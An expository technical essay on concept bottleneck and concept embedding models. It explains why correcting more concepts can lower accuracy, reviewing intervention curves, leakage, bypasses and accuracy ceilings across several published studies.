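# Why correcting more concepts can lower accuracy in concept-based models

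## Concept models, corrections, and why correcting more should help

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first predicts a set of named, human-readable concepts from its input and then predicts a label from those concepts. Given a photograph of a bird, it might produce scores for black wings, a hooked bill and a white belly, then predict the species from those scores alone. Because people can understand the concepts, someone who notices a wrong score can overwrite it and have the network predict the species again. Researchers call this a correction, or an intervention, and it is one of the main reasons to build such a model.

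Accuracy should rise as a person corrects more concepts, and it often does. But in several kinds of concept model, researchers have found that accuracy stalls, dips or falls as more concepts are corrected, and they have offered several explanations. These explanations are hard to judge without knowing what a correction changes inside each kind of model, because the same fact about a bird can enter the computation in quite different ways.

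### One bird, two stages

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived an older idea and gave it its present form. They write the model as $f(g(x))$. The concept predictor $g$ turns the input $x$ into $k$ numbers, one per concept, and the label predictor $f$ predicts the label from those numbers alone. In their bird task, $g$ is a large image network with 112 outputs, for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and $f$ is a single linear layer that chooses among 200 species. Each species' score is a weighted sum of the attribute scores. If glare on a crow's feathers leads $g$ to give "black wings" a low score, the crow's total drops and another species may score higher. A person who can see that the wings are black can overwrite the attribute score, which brings the crow's total back up.

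There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict concepts from photographs, $f$ learns to predict species from the true concept labels, and $f$ receives $g$'s predictions only at test time. In sequential training, $g$ is trained first, and $f$ then learns from $g$'s predictions, including the mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising the label loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss. A small $\lambda$ gives priority to the label. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with no concepts, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training.

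Without any corrections, the joint model had the lowest species error of the concept models on birds, at 19.9%, against 24.0% for the independent model and 24.3% for the sequential model. A standard network with no concept training had an error of 17.5%. All three concept models got only about 3% of the individual attributes wrong, so by that measure they predicted the concepts about equally well. The joint model predicts species better because its training can shift the concepts slightly towards whatever helps with that task.

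That freedom makes corrections less helpful. An independent label predictor trains on exactly the values that a person later enters as corrections, whereas the label predictors of the sequential and joint models train on the network's own scores. When Koh and colleagues graded knee arthritis from X-rays using ten clinical concepts, the independent model was slightly worse than the other two before any correction and better than both after all ten concepts were corrected. Corrections also helped the independent model most on the bird task.

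### Post-hoc and embedding models

Training a CBM in any of these ways takes concept labels for the training images, and few data sets have them. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start instead from a network that someone has already trained. For each concept they collect images that show it and images that do not (50 pairs in their experiments), record the network's internal activations on them, and fit a linear boundary between the two groups. The vector $v_i$ perpendicular to that boundary stands for concept $i$. An input with activations $h(x)$ then has the concept score

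$$s_i(x)=\frac{\langle h(x),v_i\rangle}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2},$$

and a sparse linear label predictor, fitted last, maps the scores to labels. This is a post-hoc CBM.

A short list of concepts may leave out much of what the task needs. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, the original network had an accuracy of 70.1% and its post-hoc CBM only 52.0%. To remedy this, Yuksekgonul and colleagues propose adding a residual. They freeze the post-hoc CBM, fit a second linear predictor directly to $h(x)$, and add its output to the label scores. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 68.0%. The gap was smaller on birds, where accuracy was 61.2% for the original network, 58.8% for the post-hoc CBM and 61.0% with the residual. The residual is a bypass, meaning a path by which input information reaches the label even after a correction. Overwriting a concept score changes the post-hoc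 CBM's contribution to the label scores but not the residual's.

Post-hoc CBMs came with no procedure for correcting concepts on a single input. Their designers wanted users to edit the label predictor instead, for instance to stop it from relying on a misleading concept for any input. Later researchers who corrected these models one input at a time had to devise their own procedure, so poor results from it are weaker evidence against the original design than they may seem.

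The concept embedding model (CEM), from Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, deals with missing concepts in another way. It gives each concept a vector where a CBM has a single number. For concept $i$ the network computes two vectors from the input, $c_i^+$ for "present" and $c_i^-$ for "absent", derives from the pair a probability $\hat p_i$ that the concept is present, and mixes them:

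$$\hat c_i=\hat p_i\,c_i^{+}+(1-\hat p_i)\,c_i^{-}.$$

The label predictor receives all the mixed vectors side by side. Suppose the model gives "black wings" a probability of 0.1, so the mixture is nine-tenths the "absent" vector. A person who knows the wings are black sets $\hat p_i$ to 1, and the mixture becomes the pure "present" vector. But the network computes that vector from the photograph, so two crows in different light will get different vectors. The correction selects the right vector but does not control its contents, so every concept in a CEM has a built-in bypass.

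CEM training also simulates corrections. Before computing the label loss, it replaces each $\hat p_i$ with the concept's true value with probability 0.25. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this RandInt and report that CEMs trained with it respond markedly better to corrections than those trained without it.

### Three ways to write a correction in

When the concept layer holds probabilities, a correction sets a concept's probability to 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The same rule applies to the mixing probability in a CEM.

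Many CBMs instead pass raw scores to the label predictor, because these are easier to train with. A raw score $\ell$ can be any real number, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(\ell)=1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ converts it to a probability. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) still describes CBMs this way, with the concept probability as the sigmoid of a raw score and corrections made through the score. However, no finite score gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Koh and colleagues therefore corrected a concept by setting its score to the 95th percentile of that concept's training scores for "present" or the 5th for "absent". They called the choice ad hoc and suspected that it partly explained why their sequential and joint bird models gained less from corrections. To check, they trained a joint model whose label predictor took probabilities. It responded better to corrections,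 but its error without corrections was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that used raw scores.

Percentiles also work badly for rare concepts. If fewer than 5% of training images show a concept, the 95th percentile of its scores may well come from an image that lacks it. The technique has spread nonetheless, and *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) used it for post-hoc CBMs because they lack a direct mechanism for corrections.

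An ordinary network has no concept layer to write to. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, correct one anyway, in three steps. They train a probe $q$, a small model that reads the concepts from the activations $z$ of some intermediate layer, which takes only a modest set of concept-labelled examples. They then search for new activations $z'$ that minimise

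$$\lambda\,L\big(q(z'),c'\big)+d(z,z'),$$

where $c'$ holds the wanted concept values, $L$ is the probe's loss on them and $d$ is a distance, usually the Euclidean one. Finally they run the remaining layers on $z'$ in place of $z$. The vector $c'$ covers every concept, with true values for the ones under correction and the probe's own predictions for the rest. A larger $\lambda$ pulls $z'$ harder towards the wanted values and lets it stray further from where the network started; the main experiments use 0.8, without tuning.

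The search yields a compromise, so the probe may not read exactly the wanted value from the edited activations. More fundamentally, a probe may find a concept along a direction in the activations that the later layers barely use. Laguna and colleagues warn that edits are meaningful only to the extent that the activations track the concepts and the probe reads them accurately, and that edits may otherwise do harm.

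| Model | What stands for a concept | How a correction enters | What still varies with the input after a person corrects every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM on probabilities | a number from 0 to 1 | write 0 or 1 | nothing but the concept values |
| CBM on raw scores | an unbounded number | write the 5th or 95th percentile | nothing but the concept values |
| Post-hoc CBM | a projection onto a concept vector | write the 5th or 95th percentile | nothing but the concept values |
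| Post-hoc CBM with residual | the same projection | the same | the residual |
| CEM | a mixture of two vectors | set the mixing probability to 0 or 1 | the contents of the chosen vectors |
| Ordinary network with a probe | whatever the probe reads | search for nearby activations | everything that the search leaves in place |

### The intervention curve

To see what corrections do, researchers plot an intervention curve. They correct no concepts on the test inputs, then one, then two, and so on, recomputing the predictions each time, and plot average performance against the number or share of concepts corrected. The corrections usually come from the data set's labels instead of a human expert. In the first such curves, for the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that correcting two of ten concepts reduced the typical error, as hoped, from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from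 0 to 3.

Such a curve depends on several choices, and the order in which concepts are corrected is an important one. Koh and colleagues used held-out data to set a fixed order for the X-rays and used a random order for the birds. Laguna and colleagues draw random subsets of each size and repeat the experiment with ten seeds. A rule for choosing which concept to correct next is called an intervention policy. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) report in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that an informed policy can cut task error more than tenfold relative to the usual baseline for the same number of corrections. Bird studies also tend to correct concepts in groups, with the 112 concepts forming 28 groups. Someone who says that a wing is black also implies that it isn't red or yellow, so all the wing colours are corrected together.

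The vertical axis also varies. It may show accuracy or, as in the work of Laguna and colleagues, the AUROC, which for a two-class task is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Some papers summarize the curve with one number, such as the area under it. This makes models easier to compare but falls harder to spot, since a curve that rises quickly and then falls can enclose more area than one that climbs slowly but ends higher.

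Five data sets recur in this literature:

- CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes. The usual preparation gives every bird of a species the same concept values, by majority vote, which makes the task concept-complete: the labelled concepts are enough to determine the label.
- AwA2 has 37,322 images of 50 animal species with 85 attributes, again the same for all members of a species.
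- CelebA has photographs of faces. Eight yes-or-no attributes jointly define up to 256 labels, and the models get only six of the eight as concepts, so the task is concept-incomplete by construction.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small images in ten classes. The language model GPT-3 proposed its 143 concepts, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, supplies their values.
- MIMIC-CXR has chest X-rays, 54,276 of them after filtering by Laguna and colleagues. The concepts are 13 labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports, such as fracture and pneumonia, and the task is to say whether the X-ray shows any finding.

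Researchers also make harder versions of the first two by withholding concepts. In their 2025 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues keep 22 of the bird concepts and nine of the animal ones.

### Why more true values should help

Laguna and colleagues put the common expectation informally: performance should ideally improve as a model gets more true concept values. For an ideal classifier one can prove something close to this in a few lines. Let $S$ be the set of concepts that a person has corrected and $c_S$ their true values. An ideal classifier, or Bayes classifier, has the correct probabilities and always picks the most probable label. If it keeps the input and adds the corrections to it, its accuracy is

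$$A(S)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_y P(y\mid x,c_S)\Big].$$

Now correct one more concept and call the larger set $T$. Before the new value arrives, the probability of each label is the average of what it will be afterwards:

$$P(y\mid x,c_S)=\mathbb{E}\big[P(y\mid x,c_T)\,\big|\,x,c_S\big].$$

The maximum is a convex function, so the maximum of an average never exceeds the average of the maxima:

$$\max_y P(y\mid x,c_S)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_y P(y\mid x,c_T)\,\Big|\,x,c_S\Big].$$

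Averaging both sides over all inputs gives $A(S)\le A(T)$. The accuracy of the ideal classifier cannot fall as the corrected set grows.

An example with invented numbers shows how a correction can help. Suppose a bird in a photograph has a 60% chance of being a crow and a 40% chance of being a raven, and the size of its bill is unclear. The bill is equally likely to be large or small. If it is large, the chance of a raven rises to 70%, and if it is small, the chance of a crow rises to 90%. A classifier that answers "crow" without learning the bill size is right 60% of the time. One that learns the bill size first can answer "raven" for large bills and "crow" for small ones, which is right 70% and 90% of the time, or 80% overall. The correction still turns some right answers into wrong ones, because 30% of the large-billed birds are crows. A loss on a single photograph therefore doesn't indicate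 a fault, as long as average accuracy doesn't fall.

The result assumes that the corrected concept values are true. It applies to the average over a whole population, so results on a small test set can differ by chance. Accuracy can also stay flat, since correcting a concept that the photograph already determines adds no information. Concepts can be corrected in any order, whether a policy picks them at random or chooses each one based on the input and the values so far, because the classifier never loses information. For two-class tasks, the same result holds for AUROC, because a decision rule can always ignore extra information.

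A real concept model can depart from this ideal in two ways. Its label predictor may respond badly to the values that a person writes in. The correction may also remove useful information, because writing $c_j$ into a CBM deletes the predicted score $\hat c_j$, whereas the ideal classifier in the proof keeps all the information it already had. For example, a score of 0.55 for "black wings" may contain information about other features of the photograph (the literature calls this leakage), which is lost when the score is replaced with 1. In that case, even the best possible label predictor working from the concept layer could lose accuracy when a true value is written in. If the concept labels are true and a fall in the average curve is more than noise, the fall therefore shows that the model uses corrections badly or loses information when they are made, but the curve alone does not show which.

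### A minimum standard

Never falling is one demand that a person might make of a concept model. In 2025 Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed a different one, which they call bounded intervenability. After a person corrects any set $S$ of concepts, the model's accuracy should be at least that of an ideal classifier that receives the corrected concepts and nothing else. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[\hat P_S(y\mid x)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[P(y\mid c_S)\big],$$

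where $\hat P_S(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the corrected model gives to the true label $y$. The definition in words and the formula do not quite agree. The words speak of accuracy, while the formula averages the probability of the true label. If the corrected concepts leave two species at 60% and 40%, the ideal classifier has an accuracy of 0.6, but the average on the right-hand side is $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$. The experiments in the paper compare accuracies, so the wording is the version to go by.

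The right-hand side contains no $x$, which makes this a weaker requirement than the $A(S)$ of the proof. With no corrections, the model only has to do as well as always guessing the most common label. The required accuracy rises as $S$ grows, by the same convexity argument, and in a concept-complete task it reaches 100% once $S$ includes every concept. The standard is meant to hold for any test distribution, including photographs full of noise that was absent from training, because if a person can still make out black wings through the noise, that fact is as informative as it would be in a clean photograph.

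A model can meet the standard even when corrections lower its accuracy. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% but the standard requires only 60%, the model still meets it. A model whose accuracy rises steadily from 40% to 70% can also fail the standard, because the corrected concepts alone would have supported 95%.

The ideal classifier isn't available in practice, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues approximate it with a small network that takes true concept values as input. During training, they replace each value with 0.5 with probability 0.25, and at test time they use 0.5 for every concept that nobody has corrected. The approximation is probably weakest at the left end of the curve, where nearly all the concepts are set to 0.5, because such inputs were rare in training. If the network is less accurate there than the true ideal, the benchmark is too low, and a model can reach it while still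 wasting some of the corrections.

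## Where accuracy has fallen as more concepts were corrected

An intervention curve can fail to rise steadily in several ways. It may fall steadily, with each further correction lowering accuracy and the fully corrected model doing worst. It may rise and then fall, as later corrections undo part of the gain from early ones. It may dip and then recover, so that a partly corrected model does worse than both the uncorrected and the fully corrected model. Or it may be flat, either from the start or beyond some point, because corrections don't change accuracy. The shape helps identify the cause. For example, a problem that occurs only when true and predicted values are mixed can produce a dip, but it can't explain why a fully corrected model does badly.

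Most of the curves come from three comparisons. Laguna and colleagues corrected concepts in post-hoc CBMs and ordinary networks. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares nine concept models, including a new one it introduces, CREAM. *V-CEM* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) compares plain CBMs with models that represent concepts as vectors.

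| Shape | Model and task | Source | Measure | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | Plain CBM, clothing images with incomplete concepts | Kalampalikis and colleagues | Accuracy | 5 |
| Fall | Post-hoc CBM, synthetic data with incomplete concepts | Laguna and colleagues | AUROC, AUPR | 10 |
| Slight fall | Plain CBMs, restaurant reviews and CelebA | De Santis and colleagues | Accuracy | 3 |
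| Slight fall | Ordinary network, AwA2, edits limited by cosine distance | Laguna and colleagues | AUROC | 10 |
| Fall at high correction counts | Models without a bypass, CUB and CelebA | Kalampalikis and colleagues | Accuracy | 5 |
| Slight rise, plateau or fall | Post-hoc CBM, chest X-rays | Laguna and colleagues | AUROC, AUPR | 10 |
| Plateau | Ordinary network, chest X-rays | Laguna and colleagues | AUROC, AUPR | 10 |
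| Plateau | Embedding models, restaurant reviews and CelebA | De Santis and colleagues | Accuracy | 3 |
| Plateau, then rise | An embedding model built on a causal graph, CelebA | Kalampalikis and colleagues | Accuracy | 5 |
| Rise | Post-hoc CBM, synthetic data with complete concepts | Laguna and colleagues | AUROC, AUPR | 10 |
| Rise | All models, sums of handwritten digits | De Santis and colleagues | Accuracy | 3 |

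The table has no clear case of accuracy falling and then recovering. The bird results of Kalampalikis and colleagues may include one. They report that two models "degrade under certain interventions" but don't specify where on the curve accuracy falls.

### Accuracy and AUROC can disagree

Laguna and colleagues plot AUROC and AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, and recall is the share of positive cases that the model flags. The curve plots one against the other as the cut-off for flagging changes. The other two comparisons plot accuracy, and the choice of measure can change the shape of the plot.

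A correction can lower accuracy without changing AUROC. In an invented two-class example, a model answers "positive" for any score above 0.5. Two positive cases score 0.6 and 0.7, and two negative cases score 0.3 and 0.4, so accuracy is 100% and AUROC is 1. If a correction adds 0.25 to every score, the order stays the same and AUROC remains at 1, but both negatives now score above 0.5 and accuracy drops to 50%. AUROC can also fall while accuracy stays the same. If the positives score 0.6 and 0.9 and the negatives 0.1 and 0.8, lowering the 0.9 to 0.7 leaves accuracy at 75% but cuts AUROC from 0.75 to 0.5, because that positive case now ranks below the negative at 0.8.

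With more than two classes, accuracy compares the scores of different classes for one image, while AUROC compares the scores of different images for one class. Laguna and colleagues correct a separate random subset of concepts for each test input. Partway along the curve, AUROC may therefore compare an X-ray whose pneumonia value was corrected with one whose fracture value was corrected. If those corrections shift the scores by different amounts, the ranking can get worse. At the two ends of the curve, the same concepts are corrected for every input (none or all), so the differences between subsets could by themselves produce a dip in the middle.

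A measure can also be too close to its maximum to show much improvement. On AwA2, the post-hoc CBM had an AUROC of 0.996 before any correction, so correcting concepts could raise it by at most 0.004. An improvement would be easier to see in its AUPR, which was 0.929.

### Post-hoc CBMs and ordinary networks

The clearest contrast in Laguna and colleagues comes from synthetic data, because they controlled what the concepts could explain. They generated 50,000 examples with 1,500 input features each and passed the features through a randomly initialised network to get yes-or-no attributes. A second random network turned the attributes into a two-class label. In the complete version, all 30 attributes were available as concepts, so the concepts fully determined the label. In the incomplete version, there were 120 attributes, and the models got concept labels for only 30. They plotted the median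 of the ten runs, with a band covering the middle half.

With complete concepts, corrections helped the post-hoc CBM nearly as much as they helped the best alternative, an ordinary network whose later layers Laguna and colleagues had retrained for corrections. During retraining, they edited the activations so that a random half of the concepts held their true values, then trained the layers above to predict the label from the edited activations. An ordinary network without this retraining also gained from corrections, but considerably less than a CBM. However, the post-hoc CBM needed a fair number of concept-labelled examples, and it responded considerably less to corrections when Laguna and colleagues gave it fewer.

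When the concept set was incomplete, corrections lowered the post-hoc CBM's accuracy but still raised the untuned network's on the same data. Editing the network's activations leaves much of their other content in place, whereas the post-hoc CBM predicts from only its 30 concept scores, and each correction replaces one of them. Laguna and colleagues suggest that leakage may be involved, but they did not test this.

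Adding a residual did not cure the problem, and simple arithmetic shows why. The residual $r$ depends only on the activations $h(x)$, so a correction that changes the concept values from $\hat c$ to $c'$ changes the label score by

$$\big[f(c')+r(h(x))\big]-\big[f(\hat c)+r(h(x))\big]=f(c')-f(\hat c).$$

The residual contributes the same amount to the label score before and after a correction, so the correction moves the score by exactly as much as it would without the residual. The residual can give the model a better starting point, and did so slightly in the experiments, but a correction that was harmful without it will usually be harmful with it.

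Laguna and colleagues' post-hoc CBM also differs from the original design by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, which uses separate concept boundaries and a sparse label predictor. Laguna and colleagues instead trained one linear layer to predict the concept labels from a frozen network's activations, then trained a label predictor with an architecture close to that of their other models. The fall in accuracy is therefore good evidence about two-stage training on a frozen network, but weaker evidence about the original design.

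Two-stage training probably does not fully explain the fall in accuracy either. Laguna and colleagues compared independent, sequential and joint CBMs on the complete synthetic data and on MIMIC-CXR and found comparable intervention curves. A sequential CBM is also trained in two stages, with the concept predictor first and the label predictor second. The post-hoc version differs in that its activations come from a network trained without any concepts, and it learns the concepts from a smaller set of examples.

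#### Photographs

In the main results, corrections worked well on AwA2 for both the ordinary CBM and the post-hoc one. The appendix is slightly at odds with this. It tests the residual on data sets, including AwA2, chosen because post-hoc CBMs had responded poorly to corrections. On CUB, the post-hoc CBM started visibly below the untuned network and did less well than the retrained one. Laguna and colleagues attribute this to a weak association between the bird concepts and the activations of a network that had never been trained on them.

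The CIFAR-10 experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion as its base network. Retraining a network that large as a CBM would have taken too much computation, so the comparison has no ordinary CBM. Before corrections, the post-hoc CBM had a label AUROC of 0.888, against 0.879 for the untuned network, although it predicted the concepts less well (0.675 against 0.713). Corrections improved the untuned network, and the retrained network responded best to them. Retraining had the same advantage on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, with 100 machine-generated concepts.

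On AwA2, the effect of corrections also depended on the correction method. Corrections raised the untuned network's AUROC when the search for new activations used the usual Euclidean distance, but slightly lowered it when the search used cosine distance, which compares the directions of two activation vectors but not their lengths. The concepts and their true values were the same in both cases, so the drop must come from how the procedure wrote those values into the activations.

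#### Chest X-rays

The X-ray results are the most troubling in the paper because medical diagnosis is its main motivation. On MIMIC-CXR, corrections slightly improved post-hoc CBMs, had no effect on them or made them worse, with or without a residual. On CheXpert, a similar set of 49,408 X-rays from Stanford Hospital, corrections either had no effect or made them worse. Corrections had no effect on untuned networks on either data set.

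Laguna and colleagues compare the post-hoc result to the one on incomplete synthetic data, but here the true values of the 13 concepts should nearly determine the answer. The task is only to say whether there is any finding, and a patient with pneumonia, one of the concepts, has a finding by definition. The exceptions are findings that none of the 13 concepts covers and concepts such as "support devices" that need not indicate disease. A model that predicts the label from the true concepts alone would have shown how complete the set is, but the comparison doesn't include one.

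The retrained network's results make missing information an even less likely explanation. Its performance rose visibly with corrections and overtook the CBM's. Retraining changed only the layers above the edited activations, so the network had the same lower layers and concept labels as the untuned one. The X-ray labels evidently contain usable information about the answer that the untuned network's later layers did not use. Laguna and colleagues suggest that such a network may not rely strongly on these concepts.

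Exposing the model to concept values during training wasn't enough by itself. Another of their baselines appends the concept values to the activations and trains the later layers with a random half of those values replaced by 0.5. They describe this baseline and the other alternatives to their retraining method as ineffective or even harmful on the X-rays.

### A fall that no label predictor could avoid

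Some falls follow directly from the task. Consider a CBM with no bypass. After a person corrects every concept, its label predictor receives the true concept values $c$ and nothing else, so its accuracy cannot exceed

$$A_c=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_y P(y\mid c)\Big],$$

the accuracy of an ideal classifier that knows only the concepts. If the model scores above $A_c$ before any correction, its curve has to end lower than it began, however good the label predictor is.

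Kalampalikis and colleagues provide a case where one can work out the ceiling by hand. FashionMNIST contains small grey images of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. Their incomplete version has eight concepts arranged in a hierarchy: clothes and goods at the top, then tops, bottoms, dresses, outers, accessories and shoes. The concepts single out trousers, dresses, coats and bags. But T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all have the same concept values, and so do sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. With equally common classes, the best that a classifier can do within each group of three is to name one class every time and be right a third of the time. That gives

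$$A_c=\frac{4\times 1+3\times\tfrac13+3\times\tfrac13}{10}=60\%.$$

Kalampalikis and colleagues trained a classifier on the true concepts, and it scored 60.00%. Their plain CBM scored 91.19% before any correction, which was possible only because its concept scores contained information beyond the concept values. As more concepts were corrected, its accuracy fell steadily to the level of the true-concept classifier, a loss of about 31 percentage points.

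When they added three concepts for the season in which people wear each item, the true concepts fully determined the class and the accuracy ceiling rose to 100%. The plain CBM scored 92.00% on this version without corrections, so it had room to improve, and they report no such collapse. Other models had room to improve even on the incomplete version. Before any corrections, CREAM without its bypass scored 57.10%, and a stochastic CBM, which models correlations between concepts and passes 0s and 1s to its label predictor, scored 57.68%.

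Comparing a model's starting accuracy with the ceiling helps explain a falling curve. A model that starts above the ceiling must lose accuracy by the time every concept is corrected, but a fall from below it needs another explanation. This check doesn't work for models with a bypass, which can legitimately exceed the ceiling even after every correction. It also requires the accuracy of a classifier trained on true concepts, which many papers don't report.

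### Late falls on birds and faces

Kalampalikis and colleagues observed accuracy drop at high numbers of corrections on both CUB, a data set of birds, and CelebA, a data set of faces. These drops are harder to explain because the plain CBMs started below the accuracy that a classifier reached with the true concepts. On CUB, the CBM started at 73.76%, while a linear classifier with the true concepts scored 100%. On CelebA, the task was not the 256-label one but predicting whether a person is smiling from seven facial attributes, such as high cheekbones and a slightly open mouth. The CBM started at 79.28%, and the classifier with the true concepts scored 84.51%. Replacing that classifier with a three-layer network brought no significant improvement.

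On CUB, they report that the plain CBM and the stochastic CBM lost accuracy under some corrections. They attribute this to sensitivity to "intervention noise", but don't test that explanation. In the plain CBM, a correction sets the concept to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values, the rule that works badly for rare concepts. In the stochastic CBM, a correction sets the concept to its true value. A badly chosen percentile might therefore explain the plain CBM's losses, but it cannot explain the stochastic CBM's.

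The plain CBM in this comparison was also a poor predictor of concepts. It got 80.90% of them right on CUB, compared with about 97% for the models of Koh and colleagues. Kalampalikis and colleagues group the 112 bird concepts into 27 sets in which at most one concept can be present, so a bird can have at most 27 of them, and a model that answered "absent" every time would be right at least 76% of the time. The plain CBM's concept accuracy was not far above that level, yet it identified the species correctly 73.76% of the time, so its label predictor must have been using information in the concept scores other than their yes-or-no values. The stochastic CBM had the same weakness to a lesser degree, with a concept accuracy of 90.28%. A CBM that predicts concepts well might not show the same late fall.

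Kalampalikis and colleagues found that a bypass, which they call a side-channel, seemed to lessen the drop. It routes some of the network's features around the concept layer to produce one number for each class. During training, they switch the whole side-channel off at random so that the model does not rely on it too heavily. Laguna and colleagues found that a residual made no difference, but they added it after freezing everything else. The side-channel is present while the concept path trains, so it can change what the concept scores come to contain.

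Even so, the evidence for the remedy is weak. Adding the side-channel to a plain CBM raised its accuracy without corrections only from 73.76% to 74.36% on CUB and from 79.28% to 79.55% on CelebA. In CREAM itself, the single side-channel output on CelebA was the same for every face, so it could not supply missing information about an individual photograph. Any benefit on CelebA must therefore have come from the side-channel's effect on training, from other differences between the models, or from chance. The CREAM models with and without a side-channel had hidden representations of different sizes, and on CelebA they were also trained with different weights on the concept loss.

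### Slight declines in plain CBMs

De Santis and colleagues report smaller drops in accuracy. They compared two plain CBMs, one with a linear label predictor and one with a two-layer predictor, with a CEM, Prob-CBM (a probabilistic relative of the CEM), and their own V-CEM. V-CEM gives each concept typical "present" and "absent" vectors, and a correction replaces the vector computed from the input with one of these. On ordinary test inputs, the accuracy of both plain CBMs fell slightly on two data sets as concepts were corrected, while that of the embedding models stayed stable.

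One of the data sets is CEBaB, which contains short restaurant reviews. The model predicts whether a review is positive, neutral or negative from four concepts: good food, ambiance, service and noise levels. The other is CelebA, again with a different task. The model predicts wavy hair, black hair and whether the person is male from seven concepts, including youth, smiling and lipstick.

De Santis and colleagues say that the declines are probably due to low concept accuracy, which is about 80% on these data. But low concept accuracy is usually a reason to expect correction to help more, because it gives a person more mistakes to fix. The average face has about 1.2 wrong concepts out of seven, at 83% accuracy, and the average review has about 0.8 out of four, at 80%. De Santis and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why most of their other curves are flat, arguing that high concept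 accuracy leaves little room for improvement.

Their own table of concept accuracies provides a better test.

| Model | Concept accuracy, CEBaB | Concept accuracy, CelebA | Curve on these data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, linear label predictor | 80.33% | 83.02% | Slight decline |
| CBM, two-layer label predictor | 80.81% | 82.91% | Slight decline |
| CEM | 79.51% | 82.77% | Stable |
| Prob-CBM | 80.70% | 82.93% | Stable |
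| V-CEM | 80.37% | 83.04% | Stable |

The CEM predicted concepts slightly worse than both plain CBMs on both data sets, but its label accuracy did not fall as more concepts were corrected. Low concept accuracy therefore cannot cause a decline by itself, though it may contribute alongside another factor. For example, a label predictor trained on unreliable concept scores may learn to use them in a way that does not suit true values, which would hurt a CBM without necessarily hurting a CEM.

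The ceiling on accuracy from the true concepts may also explain the decline on CelebA. Smiling and high cheekbones are weak predictors of black hair. The plain CBMs scored 49.75% and 51.01%, against 64.49% for the CEM. If the seven true attributes support less than 50% accuracy, the plain CBMs had to get worse as more concepts were corrected. This remains a guess, because De Santis and colleagues do not report the accuracy of a classifier trained on the true concepts.

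To make the comparison fair, De Santis and colleagues trained the plain CBMs with RandInt, the simulated corrections used in CEM training. The CBMs' accuracy still fell as more concepts were corrected, so a lack of training with corrections is a less likely cause here than it would be elsewhere.

The declines are small, and each model had only three training runs. On the restaurant reviews, the two-layer CBM's accuracy without corrections had a standard deviation of 5.88 points across runs. Accuracy fell in both CBMs and on both data sets, which makes pure chance less plausible, but these results would be weak evidence on their own. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* also reports that error rises in plain CBMs as concepts are corrected.

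### Embedding models on ordinary inputs

Most of the evidence against embedding models comes from noisy or otherwise shifted inputs, where corrections help CEMs less than they should. There is little evidence that correcting more concepts lowers their accuracy on ordinary inputs. In tests by De Santis and colleagues, the accuracy of CEM, Prob-CBM and V-CEM stayed stable or rose. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) show that CEMs overcome the limits of an incomplete concept set when concepts are corrected on ordinary inputs, while plain CBMs remain less accurate.

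Kalampalikis and colleagues add two embedding models that arrange their concepts in a causal graph. On CelebA, the causally reliable CBM's accuracy barely changed over the first few corrections and improved only after more than five of the seven concepts were corrected. The causal concept graph model surpassed the classifier with true concepts on CelebA, which its bypass makes possible. When that model had to discover its own graph on the clothing images, its accuracy started very low and rose substantially only after most of the corrections. Accuracy was lowest before any corrections, so the curve does not show a fall caused by correcting concepts. Without corrections, accuracy was 68.81% on the incomplete version, with a standard deviation of 14.65 points across runs.

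In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) note that previous studies had found that corrections can increase a CBM's error, depending on its architecture and on the concept labels available in training. They cite the original CEM paper for the dependence on labels. They also argue that RandInt does not specifically train a CEM to do better with more corrections, because it penalises a wrong task prediction equally however many concepts are already correct. This gives reason to expect that CEMs will improve less than hoped as more concepts are corrected, but it does not show that their accuracy falls.

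These results don't show that embedding models keep their accuracy on ordinary inputs, either. Neither graph-based model could run on the bird data, one because it was too slow and the other because its graph could not handle two-way links between concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues therefore have no embedding results on the task with the most concepts, where the late fall in accuracy appeared in other models. They also tried an energy-based CBM, which scores how well an input, a set of concepts and a label fit together, but could not get it to work satisfactorily in their setting.

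Accuracy that stays stable as concepts are corrected may not be a good sign. On the restaurant reviews, the CEM had an accuracy of 80.12%, almost the same as the 80.20% of an ordinary network with no concepts. Corrections may have had nothing to add, or the label predictor may have relied on input information in the concept vectors and depended little on which vector a person had selected.

Kalampalikis and colleagues show that second possibility in CREAM. They measured how much of the model's predictive power came through the concepts and how much through the side-channel, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. They then varied how often they switched off the side-channel during training. On the complete clothing data, the models that relied more on concepts gained more accuracy from corrections. If a model ignores its concepts, correcting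 them does not change its accuracy, so its curve is flat.

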